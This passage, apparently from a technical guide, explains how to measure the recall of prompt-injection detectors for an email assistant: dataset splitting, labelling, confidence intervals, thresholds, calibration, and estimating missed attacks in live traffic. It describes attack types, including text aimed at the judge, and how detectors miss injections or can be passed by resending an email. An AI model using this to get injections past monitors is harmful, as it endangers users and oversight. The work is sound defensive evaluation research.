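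*When Benchmarks Lie* shows how much the split matters. Its classifier ranked a random attack above a random harmless text 99.7% of the time when the test examples were new but came from datasets used in training. When the researchers tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training, this fell to 91.2%. The drop varied widely. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on one set of attempts to extract a password, but barely changed on another dataset.

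Those results come from trained classifiers. A prompted judge doesn't learn from the calibration set, but its developer does, by reading the missed attacks and adding sentences to the prompt. Each addition makes the judge better at those particular attacks, so if the held-out set contains close variants of them, the measured improvement will be larger than the real one.

How to split the data depends on what the developer wants to know. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest splitting the contest data by team and phase, which tests the judge on new authors who may use familiar techniques. Holding out a whole family of attacks tests it on unfamiliar techniques, which can be much harder. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier's recall on openly harmful requests was 71% when it had trained on another dataset of such requests and 45% when it had trained on none. For indirect injections, recall was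 almost the same in both cases (62.3% and 61.6%).

Some further precautions take little effort. *From Detection to Decision* fixed all its prompts, models and thresholds before running the final test. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) used one threshold for all 16 benchmarks instead of choosing the best one for each. They also included a control with random labels. A detector trained on random labels should do no better than chance, so a good score would point to an error in the evaluation.

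The training data of the judge's underlying language model may also include public attacks. To rule this out for AgentDojo, *Passing the Test You Trained On* included a judge built on Llama 3.1, whose training data ended six months before AgentDojo came out. Developers who use newer models usually can't make that check, which is a good reason to hold out some unpublished attacks.

### Labelling the examples

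A developer who inserts an attack into a clean email already knows its label. People have to read real emails, contest submissions and red-team finds to label them. Two annotators should label each one independently, without seeing the judge's verdict.

Suppose they label 1,000 emails. Both call 80 of them attacks and 880 harmless. Each also marks 20 as attacks that the other considers harmless. They agree on 96% of the emails, but most of that agreement is easy, because most of the emails are obviously harmless. Each annotator calls 10% of the emails attacks, so if they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they improved on chance:

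κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.78

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The annotators disagreed about 40 of the 120 emails that at least one of them called an attack. Recall on this set will depend heavily on who settles those 40 cases.

A third person, or the two annotators together, should decide each disputed case and write down the reason. If many disputes have the same cause, the rule is probably unclear, and the annotators should revise it and check their earlier labels. The developer can also calculate recall with and without the disputed emails. A large gap would mean the result depends on borderline decisions.

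A language model can label far more emails than people can, but it may make the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose a set contains 1,000 real attacks, and the labelling model calls the 100 subtlest ones harmless. A judge built on a similar model misses the same 100 and another 50, so its true recall is 85%. But the set now has only 900 labelled attacks, of which the judge catches 850, so its measured recall is 94.4%. The 100 mislabelled attacks are also scored as harmless emails that the judge correctly passed.

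Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to label contest submissions, then checked 200 of its labels by hand and agreed with 198. The model had labelled the other two submissions, both very indirect attacks, as not being attacks. This is a good result, but a judge might also miss attacks of this kind.

Some labels don't depend on a model. Biswas used simple programs to check whether certain attacks had worked, for example by looking for emoji or for an answer in a language other than English. Where no such check exists, people should label a random sample that includes emails the model classified as harmless. If they review only the emails the model flagged, they won't find the attacks it missed.

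### How label errors change recall

Suppose 10% of the examples labelled as attacks are really harmless, and the judge has a true recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 1,000 labelled attacks, 900 are real, and the judge flags 855 of them. It also flags one of the 100 harmless examples. The developer counts 856 detections and reports a recall of 85.6%.

If *e* is the share of labelled attacks that are harmless, *r* is the true recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then:

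apparent recall = (1 − *e*)*r* + *ef*

The miss rate appears to be 14.4%, almost three times the true 5%. Even a perfect judge would appear to catch only 90% of attacks in this set, so a developer who kept trying to improve the score would end up training the judge to flag harmless text.

This calculation assumes that the judge treats the mislabelled examples like any other harmless text. However, *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that human labelling errors are correlated with the text. A harmless email that somebody labelled as an attack probably looks like one, so the judge may flag it too. If the judge flagged half of the mislabelled emails, its apparent recall would be 90.5%.

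Attacks mislabelled as harmless inflate the measured false-positive rate. If 1% of the supposedly harmless emails contain attacks, the same judge appears to raise false alarms on 1.9% of them, almost twice the true rate, because about half of those alarms are correct.

The quickest way to find label errors is to read the cases where the judge and the label disagree. In the first example, 99 of the 144 apparent misses are labelling mistakes. But correcting only these errors can only raise the judge's score, so annotators should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the judge and the label agree.

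### A sample set for an email assistant

The table below shows an example set, not a recommended standard, for a judge that sees the user's task and reads each email before the assistant does. The numbers show the balance between groups, and the next section covers how many examples a reliable estimate needs.

| Group | Source | Examples | Keep together when splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | | **1,000** | |
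| Ask for an unrelated task, such as a recipe | BIPIA instructions and new ones, inserted into real emails | 200 | Variants of the same instruction |
| Change the content or form of the answer | BIPIA instructions and new ones, inserted into real emails | 200 | Variants of the same instruction |
| Try to send or forward messages | LLMail-Inject emails that triggered the tool, with a limit per team | 250 | Emails from the same team |
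| Any goal, written against this assistant | Red-team finds | 200 | Attacks by the same tester |
| Include text aimed at the judge | Attacks from the other groups with a sentence added | 100 | Each attack and its original |
| Real attempts | Incidents and user reports | 50 | Emails from the same campaign |
| **Harmless emails** | | **3,000** | |
| Ordinary messages | Consenting users' inboxes | 2,000 | Messages in the same thread |
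| Instructions for the recipient | Consenting users' inboxes | 500 | Messages in the same thread |
| Instructions that the assistant needs for the task | Written by staff and checked by annotators | 200 | Variants of the same email |
| Trigger words or quoted attacks | Newsletters, security notices and NotInject-style sentences in emails | 300 | Issues of the same newsletter |

The judge's developer should keep each original email in the same split as its injected copies, to avoid tuning on one version and testing on another. The set leaves out the deepset messages because this judge doesn't screen what the user types.

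A quarter of these examples are attacks, probably far more than in any real inbox, so the developer would have to recalculate precision with a realistic base rate.

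## Measuring recall on a labelled set

Suppose a developer tests the email judge on 200 attacks from the held-out set and it catches 190. The measured recall is 95%, but another 200 attacks of the same kinds would probably give a slightly different figure, so the developer needs to know how much it could vary.

### How uncertain a recall figure is

A confidence interval gives a range of true recalls that fit the test result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good default for a proportion such as recall. If the judge catches a share *p* of *n* attacks, the ends of the interval are:

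(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 190 attacks caught out of 200, the interval runs from 91.0% to 97.3%, so the judge's miss rate could plausibly be from 2.7% to 9.0%.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it gives a similar answer, 92.0% to 98.0%. But if the judge catches every attack, the part under the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to 100%, even if the test had only ten attacks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives this as one reason to avoid the formula in tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. If a judge catches all 50 attacks in a test, the Wilson interval is 92.9% to 100%.

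If a judge catches all *n* attacks in a test, the developer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a judge with true recall *r* catches all *n* with probability *r*^*n*, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1 − 3/*n*. The sample set in the previous section had 50 real attack attempts, so a judge that caught all of them could still have a miss rate of almost 6% on such attacks.

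To claim a recall of at least 99%, the developer needs 0.99^*n* to be 5% or less, which first happens at *n* = 299.

| Recall to demonstrate | Independent attacks needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Supporting a claim of 99% recall takes 299 attacks if the judge misses none, and 473 if it misses one. The developer has to choose the number before the test, because adding attacks until the result looks good makes the calculation invalid. Choosing more than the minimum is wise, because even a judge with a true recall of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attacks without a miss.

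The miss rate for each group of attacks needs its own interval, which can be wide. In Biswas's tests, the larger Prompt Guard model missed 13 of 60 injections that inserted scams or misinformation into documents, a miss rate of 21.7% with an interval from 11.7% to 33.3%.

### When attacks share a template

If a judge catches one variant of an attack, it will probably catch the others, so each extra variant adds less information than a new attack would. Suppose *n* attacks come in groups of *m* variants. They carry about as much information as this many independent attacks:

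*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the judge's verdicts on two variants from the same group. It is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if the judge always gives both variants the same verdict.

If 1,000 attacks consist of 20 variants of each of 50 templates, and results for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 1,000/10.5, or about 95, independent attacks. A judge that catches all 1,000 could still have a miss rate of about 3%, compared with 0.3% if the attacks were all independent. Writing another 20 variants of each template would raise the effective number of attacks from 95 to 98, while writing 50 new templates with 20 variants each would double it to 190.

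The size of this effect varies. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) examined reading tests in which several questions share a passage. On one test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. On another test, the standard error rose by only 10%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

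A developer can account for grouping by resampling whole templates. Software draws 50 templates at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, and calculates recall on their variants. It repeats this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Miller gives a formula for the same purpose, and *evalci* (2026) is a software library for such calculations.

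These methods need a reasonable number of templates and at least a few misses. If the judge caught every attack, every resample gives 100% recall, and a developer can't estimate the correlation from the data. A cautious developer can then count each template as one attack. Fifty templates without a miss would support a claim of about 94% recall, however many variants each template has.

### When the judge's verdict varies

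Language models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so a judge may flag an email on one run and pass it on the next. Repeated runs give a better estimate of how often the judge misses each attack, but they don't add new attacks, so ten runs on each of 200 attacks should not count as 2,000 independent results. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each attack and calculating the uncertainty from the 200 averages.

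Repeated runs also bring diminishing returns, because they reduce the noise from the judge but not the noise from the choice of attacks. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeating runs would help less with a judge whose verdict on most attacks stays the same from run to run.

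Lowering a model's temperature setting makes its output less random, but Miller advises against doing this just to get steadier results, because it changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Developers should test the judge at the temperature it will use in production. A single run is enough if the developer takes the judge's score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and the judge does not write out its reasoning first.

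Two judges with the same average recall can differ in how easily an attacker gets past them. Suppose both have 95% recall, but one always misses the same 5% of attacks and the other has a 5% chance of missing each attack on each run. Over ten runs, the first judge misses 5% of the attacks at least once, and the second misses about 40% at least once. An attacker could get past the second judge by resending the same email, so the developer should report the share of attacks missed at least once as well as the average. A majority vote over the ten runs would make the second judge look almost perfect, but the application will run it only once per email.

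### Comparing two judges

When two judges read the same attacks, the developer should compare their verdicts attack by attack. Suppose judge A misses 30 of 300 attacks and judge B misses 18. If they had read separate sets of attacks, the interval for the four-point difference would run from −0.3 to 8.3 points, and the judges might be equally good. If they read the same set, and 15 attacks got past both judges, 15 got past only A, and 3 got past only B, the interval narrows to between 1.3 and 6.7 points, which favours B. Miller describes this pairing as a free gain in precision, since two models usually do badly on the same questions.

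Judge B may have caught more attacks because it flags more of everything, so the comparison also has to take false alarms into account.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

For detectors that return a score, the usual solution is to set each one's threshold so that they all flag the same share of harmless text, often 1%, and then compare recall. The classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie*, which is built on a language model's activations, caught 66.7% of indirect injections at its default threshold, compared with 37.3% for Prompt Guard. But it also flagged 6.8% of harmless texts, while Prompt Guard flagged 0.4%. When the classifier's threshold was raised until it also flagged 0.4%, its recall fell to 20.5%, below Prompt Guard's.

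If the judge outputs only yes or no, the developer can still compare it with another detector by setting that detector's threshold so that both have the same false-positive rate.

The right false-positive rate depends on how many false alarms people can tolerate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, so readers with different tolerances can use the same results.

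A threshold set on a small sample is uncertain. Biswas set thresholds on 399 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive target allowed about four false alarms. The false-positive rate on new prompts of the same kind could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.5%. The developer should therefore set the threshold on one part of the data and measure the false-positive rate on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* used the same harmless texts for both, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

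A larger sample doesn't help if it is the wrong kind of text. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals, with each threshold set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At those thresholds, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model it ran on. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts transferred better to another. The email judge's threshold should therefore be set on harmless emails in the format the judge will receive.

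Splitting long documents into pieces also leads to more false alarms. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a detector that cut a 2,000-word document into 402 overlapping pieces. If each piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 98% of harmless documents that long. The developer should set the threshold using whole documents, including some long ones.

### What AUROC, F1 and accuracy leave out

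AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector's scores separate attacks from harmless text, without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, so it is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

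A detector can have a high AUROC and still have zero recall at the threshold a developer would use. Suppose 8% of harmless emails score higher than every attack, and the other 92% score lower than every attack. The AUROC is then 0.92. But any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags that 8% of harmless emails, so at a false-positive rate of 5% the detector catches no attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a very similar case. On one type of jailbreak, a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 caught 11.4% of attacks while flagging 5.4% of harmless prompts. At a slightly lower threshold, it caught every attack and flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, no detector based on internal signals averaged more than 41.6% recall across the 12 types of jailbreak, although the best had an average AUROC of 0.962.

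AUROC can also rank detectors in the wrong order. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) compared two encoder classifiers for prompt injection and found that one was worse at most false-positive rates but better at rates below 10%, where a real application would operate.

F1 depends on a threshold, but it also depends on the base rate because it includes precision. The judge in the first section had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Its F1 is 0.94 if half the inputs are attacks, 0.62 if 1% are, and 0.15 if 0.1% are. A developer can therefore raise F1 just by adding attacks to the test set. F1 also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely what an application needs. Accuracy has both problems and, as the first section showed, can be higher for a filter that flags nothing than for a useful judge.

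AUROC is still useful for diagnosing poor recall. If AUROC is high, a different threshold may help, but if it is near 0.5, changing the threshold won't help.

### A threshold carried to new kinds of attack

Developers often choose a threshold on whatever labelled data they have and then use it on everything. Biswas tested this practice by setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in deepset's collection of direct injections, then leaving it unchanged for other types of attack. The first four columns of figures are miss rates, and the last is the AUROC for the injections in the column before it.

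| Detector | Direct injections | Jailbreaks | Scams or misinformation in a document | Output changes in a document | AUROC, output changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 8.1% | 46.7% | 80.5% | 0.909 |
| Prompt Guard, larger | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 0.625 |
| ProtectAI's encoder | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 0.424 |
| Prompt Guard, smaller | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 0.585 |

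All four detectors did well on jailbreaks, and someone who tested only on those would think the larger Prompt Guard almost perfect.

The judge and the encoders failed on the output changes for different reasons. The judge's threshold was too strict for documents, although its scores still separated attacks from harmless text fairly well. The encoders' scores for attacks and harmless documents overlapped heavily. When Biswas reset the encoders' thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the larger Prompt Guard missed 96.0% of the attacks, ProtectAI's encoder missed 99.3% and the smaller Prompt Guard missed all of them. These miss rates are higher than before because the old thresholds allowed more false alarms.

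Biswas concludes that the judge needs only a better threshold, but does not report how many attacks it would catch with one. The judge's AUROC of 0.909 isn't enough to determine that. If the scores of attacks and harmless documents followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would correspond to a recall of about 33% at a 1% false-positive rate and 60% at 5%. The real scores may be distributed differently, so recall could be higher or lower, but the judge might still miss most of these attacks with a new threshold.

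Biswas also tried thresholds based on other harmless texts. On the same 60 scam and misinformation injections, the larger Prompt Guard missed 21.7% with a threshold from deepset's harmless prompts, 68.3% with one from harmless documents and 85.0% with one from the harmless prompts in the jailbreak dataset. With a threshold from NotInject, whose harmless prompts contain suspicious words, it missed all of them. A recall figure "at a 1% false-positive rate" is therefore incomplete without a description of the harmless text used to set the threshold.

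### What a low score means

A detector's score of 0.02 can be read as a 2% chance of an attack only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the inputs with that score are attacks. To check calibration, researchers sort inputs into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of attacks. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin.

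The larger Prompt Guard had an expected calibration error of 0.062 on the scam and misinformation injections, which looks good, but Biswas calculated an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. The ideal score for an attack is 1, so the detector gave real attacks an average score of about 0.09.

The pooled figure looked good because the 60 attacks were mixed with 778 harmless documents. A detector that scored every document zero would have a pooled error of only 0.072, the share of attacks in the set. Biswas proves that, in general, if a detector misses *m* attacks among *N* inputs by scoring them near zero, those misses add at most *m*/*N* to the pooled error. Ten such misses in 10,000 documents add at most 0.001, so pooled calibration error is least sensitive to misses when attacks are rare.

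The attack-only error also has a weakness, because it measures how low the attacks score, whether the cause is bad calibration or an inability to tell attacks from harmless text. For example, a detector that gave all 838 documents a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, since 7.2% of them are attacks, but its attack-only error would be 0.928.

Biswas also proposes measuring severity, which is one minus the detector's score, averaged over the attacks it missed. A severity near 1 means the detector scored its misses as almost certainly harmless. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for the judge and all three encoders wherever there were enough misses to calculate it, although miss rates ranged from 8% to 97%.

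This result largely reflects the very low thresholds. A missed attack must score below the threshold *t*, so its severity must be at least 1 − *t*. The larger Prompt Guard had a threshold of 0.004, so its severity had to be at least 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this floor and checked how far below the thresholds the missed attacks scored. Their average scores were about 0.001 to 0.007, two to thirty times lower than the thresholds. The misses were therefore not borderline, but severity alone would not have shown that.

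Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer, a common safeguard, does not catch confident misses. If the reviewer sees only emails with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, an attack that scores 0.002 will never reach them. Biswas makes this argument without testing it, and it applies most clearly when "uncertain" means a score near 0.5. The developer could instead send the reviewer the highest-scoring 2% of the emails that passed, whatever their scores. That might catch some of the judge's misses, because the judge tends to score attacks higher than harmless documents even when both score near zero. It would do little for ProtectAI's encoder, which ranked the output-changing attacks slightly below harmless documents on average.

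### Whether the missed attacks work

A high miss rate matters less if the missed attacks have no effect. Biswas tested whether the injections worked by asking two target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, to summarise the 210 injected documents. The targets had no other defence. The injections succeeded 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one, and the targets almost never did the same things when the documents had no injections. Requests to use emoji always worked, while requests to translate the answer or encode it in base64 worked a third to half of the time.

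The next table gives the share of successful attacks that each encoder missed, and the share of all attacks that it missed and that also succeeded. Each cell gives the result for the larger target model first, then the smaller one.

| Detector | Successful attacks that it missed | All attacks that it missed and that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, larger | 60%, 53% | 25%, 23% |
| ProtectAI's encoder | 64%, 68% | 26%, 29% |
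| Prompt Guard, smaller | 97%, 98% | 40%, 42% |

The encoders therefore let through most of the attacks that worked. The attacks they missed were about as likely to work as the ones they caught. Biswas did not give the same breakdown for the judge, so the attacks it missed could be more or less likely to work than the ones it caught.

The combined figure in the last column is close to what a user of the whole system would experience, and it depends on the target model. A better-defended assistant might follow few of these injections, even behind the same detector. A developer should report the detector's recall and the combined figure separately, because changing the assistant can alter the combined figure without affecting recall.

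### Testing on sources left out of tuning

The figures so far describe attacks like those in the test set. To test how a detector handles attacks from elsewhere, *When Benchmarks Lie* uses leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means training the detector on all the datasets but one, testing it on that one, and repeating this until each dataset has been held out once.

The study's Llama-3.1-8B classifier, described in the previous section, looked nearly perfect with ordinary train/test splits, but its AUROC fell by 8.4 percentage points, to 0.912, when whole datasets were held out of training. Classifiers built on three other language models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Seven standard techniques for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources barely helped. The best raised average accuracy by 0.7 points, and the worst lowered it by 1.75.

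Performance on a single dataset can be much worse than the average. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the classifier on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, while one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The best threshold also varied by dataset, from 0.01 to 0.73, so no single threshold would have suited them all.

*When Benchmarks Lie* also reports that three existing detectors caught between 7% and 37% of indirect attacks aimed at agents:

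| Detector | Recall on indirect attacks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard, Meta's safety model | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Judge on Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% | 4.4% |

The 7.1% is poor evidence about LLM judges in general because it comes from a small model with a plain prompt. As earlier sections showed, other prompts raised that model's recall considerably. LlamaGuard is mainly meant to detect harmful requests, and it caught 97.4% of those. Still, the range of results shows that a detector sold as a general safety filter may catch few indirect injections.

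A prompted judge has no training set, but its developer can use the same method by writing the prompt and setting the threshold on every source except one, such as the contest emails, and then testing on that source. Rewriting the prompt for every source takes time, so a developer might repeat only the threshold step for each one and keep a single source out of both steps until the final test.

Even a good result on one unseen source may not carry over to the next. *Passing the Test You Trained On* ranked 15 detectors by recall on BIPIA and on the agent benchmark AgentDojo, with thresholds set for 1% false alarms on each benchmark. The two rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means the same order. PIGuard, whose training data included BIPIA inputs, came first on BIPIA with 95.1% recall but caught only 2.1% of injections on AgentDojo. Another detector, Prismor,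 caught 72.2% on AgentDojo and 15.2% on a second agent benchmark. False-alarm rates were more consistent, and detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing also uses fixed attacks, so it can't replace a test in which attackers adapt to the judge. It may be too easy if the datasets resemble one another more than they resemble real attacks.

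### What to report

Anyone who publishes a recall figure for a judge should include at least the following:

- the number of attacks tested and caught, and the number of separate templates or other groups they came from
- a 95% interval that allows for the grouping
- the false-positive rate on held-out harmless text, with a description of that text
- the threshold, the data used to set it, and confirmation that it stayed fixed during the test
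- recall for each type of attack, with the worst result shown
- recall on at least one source that the developer did not use for tuning
- the judge's model version, prompt and temperature, the number of runs per attack, and the share of attacks missed at least once
- the number of inputs for which the judge gave no usable verdict, and whether these counted as flags or passes
- the share of missed attacks that worked on a named target model
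- whether the attackers could adapt, and how many attempts they had

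## Estimating missed attacks in live traffic

A developer can't use a labelled set to count the attacks that the judge missed in last week's emails, because nobody has labelled those emails. Reviewers usually read only the emails that the judge flags, so they can measure its precision but not its recall, because they don't read the emails that contain the missed attacks.

Suppose a judge with 80% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate screens a million emails, 100 of which contain an injection.

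| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries an injection | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,000 | 995,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 4,080 | 995,920 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate of one in 10,000 is invented, but *Passing the Test You Trained On* assumes that a deployed detector sees far more harmless text than attacks.

Reviewers who read all 4,080 flagged emails will learn that the judge's precision is about 2%. To learn its recall, they also need to estimate how many attacks are among the 996,000 emails that passed. The true number is 20. If they label 3,000 of the passed emails at random, they will find 0.06 attacks on average, and 94% of the time they will find none. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, finding none means only that fewer than about 1,000 attacks got through, so recall could be as low as 7%. If they find one, scaling up gives an estimate of 332 missed attacks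 and a recall of 19%. Neither result would show that the judge's true recall is 80%. The reviewers would have to label about 50,000 passed emails to find one missed attack on average.

Labelling mistakes make this harder. If reviewers wrongly label one in a thousand harmless emails as an attack, they will count three harmless emails among the 3,000 as missed attacks, fifty times the expected number of real misses.

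Social media companies have a similar problem with posts that break their rules. Meta has people label samples of what users see to estimate how many views of violating posts it failed to prevent. For the rarest violations, it finds too few examples to give an estimate, so it reports only an upper limit.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors tend to order a definitive test for patients whose screening test was positive, so a study of the patients with definitive results includes too few of the cases that screening missed.

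*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes an early correction by Begg and Greenes, which works out the share of real cases separately for positive and negative screening results. Applied to the judge, let *F* and *P* be the numbers of flagged and passed emails, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of attacks among the reviewed emails in each group. Then:

recall = *Fa* / (*Fa* + *Pb*)

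This works if the choice of emails to review depends only on the judge's verdict. Suppose reviewers pick 3,000 passed emails that look odd and find six attacks. If they pool these with the 80 flagged attacks, recall appears to be 80/86, or 93%. If they apply the correction, the six attacks scale up to 1,992 and recall appears to be 4%. The reviewers need to choose the emails at random, or at least know how likely each email was to be chosen.

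### Sampling suspicious emails more often

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on suspicious emails, as long as they record each email's chance of selection. They then count each miss they find as one divided by that chance:

estimated misses = Σ 1/*π*ᵢ

Here *πᵢ* is the chance of selecting email *i*, and the sum covers the missed attacks in the sample. An attack that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five.

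Suppose the judge gives scores, and 15 of the 20 missed attacks are among the 10,000 passed emails with the highest scores. The reviewers label 2,000 of those 10,000 and 1,000 of the other 985,920. They will find about three misses in the high-scoring group, and each counts as five, which gives an estimate of 15 for that group. They will almost certainly find none in the rest, but if they did find one, it would count as 986. The estimate is right on average, but it will usually be too low and very occasionally be far too high.

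Concentrating labels on high-scoring emails also raises the upper limit on missed attacks. If reviewers find no misses in 1,000 low-scoring emails, the low-scoring traffic could still contain up to about 3,000 attacks, compared with 1,000 if they spread all 3,000 labels evenly. The higher limit matters because Biswas found that judges can give real attacks very low scores.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant. The constant ensures that every post can be selected, since no weighting can make up for posts that could never be chosen. Using the score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times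 compared with sampling by views alone.

In a simulation with a 0.5% violation rate, Dobi and colleagues found that using the score to choose the sample narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample more heavily on high-risk posts, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the estimate. When the score became worse at identifying violations, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. This is useful for estimating missed injections because a judge's scores may become less informative as attackers change their methods.

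With Pinterest's typical settings, an LLM supplies 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy. Dobi and colleagues warn that when 0.1% of posts violate a policy, a labeller with a 0.1% false-positive rate is wrong about roughly half the violations it reports. Missed attacks in the email example are fifty times rarer, so the same labeller, reading every passed email, would wrongly flag about 1,000 emails as missed attacks and correctly flag at most 20.

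Better sampling designs can also reduce the number of labels needed. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide inputs into groups, then sample likely errors more often within each group. On one set of images, this cut the estimate's average squared error to about a ninth of that from random sampling. On another dataset, it did worse than favouring likely errors without the groups. The lowest error rate in their tests was 0.44%, about 200 times the share of missed attacks among the passed emails here. Neither they nor Dobi and colleagues tested prompt injection.

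### Following up other warnings

A developer can also run a second detector on the emails that the judge passed and have people review whatever it flags. Suppose the judge caught 80 attacks and the reviewers confirm 12 more. The judge missed at least those 12, so its recall on this traffic was at most 80/92, or 87%. This limit holds for any two detectors, as long as the reviewers are right.

To get an estimate instead of a limit, the developer needs to know what share of the judge's misses the second detector catches:

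estimated misses = confirmed misses / share caught by the second detector

If the share is 60%, the 12 confirmed attacks imply 20 misses and a recall of 80%. If it is 30%, they imply 40 misses and a recall of 67%. The developer could measure this share on a labelled set, but it may differ for attacks in live traffic.

Developers can also discover missed attacks from the harm that follows. If the assistant forwards an inbox to a stranger, or a user reports a strange summary, investigators can trace the problem to the email that caused it. These cases are valuable because the attack clearly worked, and the developer can add them to the calibration set.

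But developers may discover few misses this way. If the assistant obeys one in five of the 20 missed attacks and somebody notices half of the results, the developer will hear about two. Dividing two by 0.2 × 0.5 recovers the 20, but nobody knows what fraction of successful attacks people notice. A user is more likely to notice a pancake recipe in a summary than a copy of a document sent to an outside address, so the most harmful attacks may go unreported.

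User reports may not show whether misses are increasing. At Pinterest, the estimated share of views that went to violating posts correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Reports could track injections even less closely, since the user may never see the injected text.

### Capture-recapture with two detectors

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two detectors to estimate how many attacks both missed. Biologists developed the method to count wild animals. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group. If 60% of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about 60% of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software.

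Here, each detector reads all the emails and people confirm every attack it flags. If the judge finds *n*₁ attacks, the second detector finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, Chapman's estimator gives the total:

total attacks = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

The judge has found 80 attacks. Suppose the second detector finds 60, made up of 48 that the judge also found and the 12 misses that reviewers confirmed earlier. The formula gives 81 × 61 / 49 − 1, or about 100 attacks in total, so the judge's recall is about 80%. The standard variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 92 to 108 attacks, or a recall of 74% to 87%.

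That is much more informative than 3,000 random labels, but it depends on the two detectors finding attacks independently. The second detector caught 48 of the judge's 80 finds, or 60%, and the estimate assumes that it also caught 60% of the judge's misses. As earlier sections showed, detectors often miss the same attacks. If the traffic contained another 50 attacks that neither detector can recognise, the counts would be the same. The estimate would still be 80%, but the true recall would be 80/150, or 53%. The interval would not reflect this error, because it allows only for chance.

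If the developer chose the second detector because it catches what the judge misses, however, the method will tend to overestimate the number of missed attacks.

*A Capture-Recapture Approach for Estimation of Detection Probabilities in Aerial Surveys* (Maxim, Harrington and Kennedy, 1981) states the assumption of independence and also assumes no false positives, so people have to confirm the finds. *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests* (Böhning and Patilea, 2008) covers the medical version of the problem, where disease status is confirmed only for patients who test positive. A team that reviews only flagged emails faces much the same situation.

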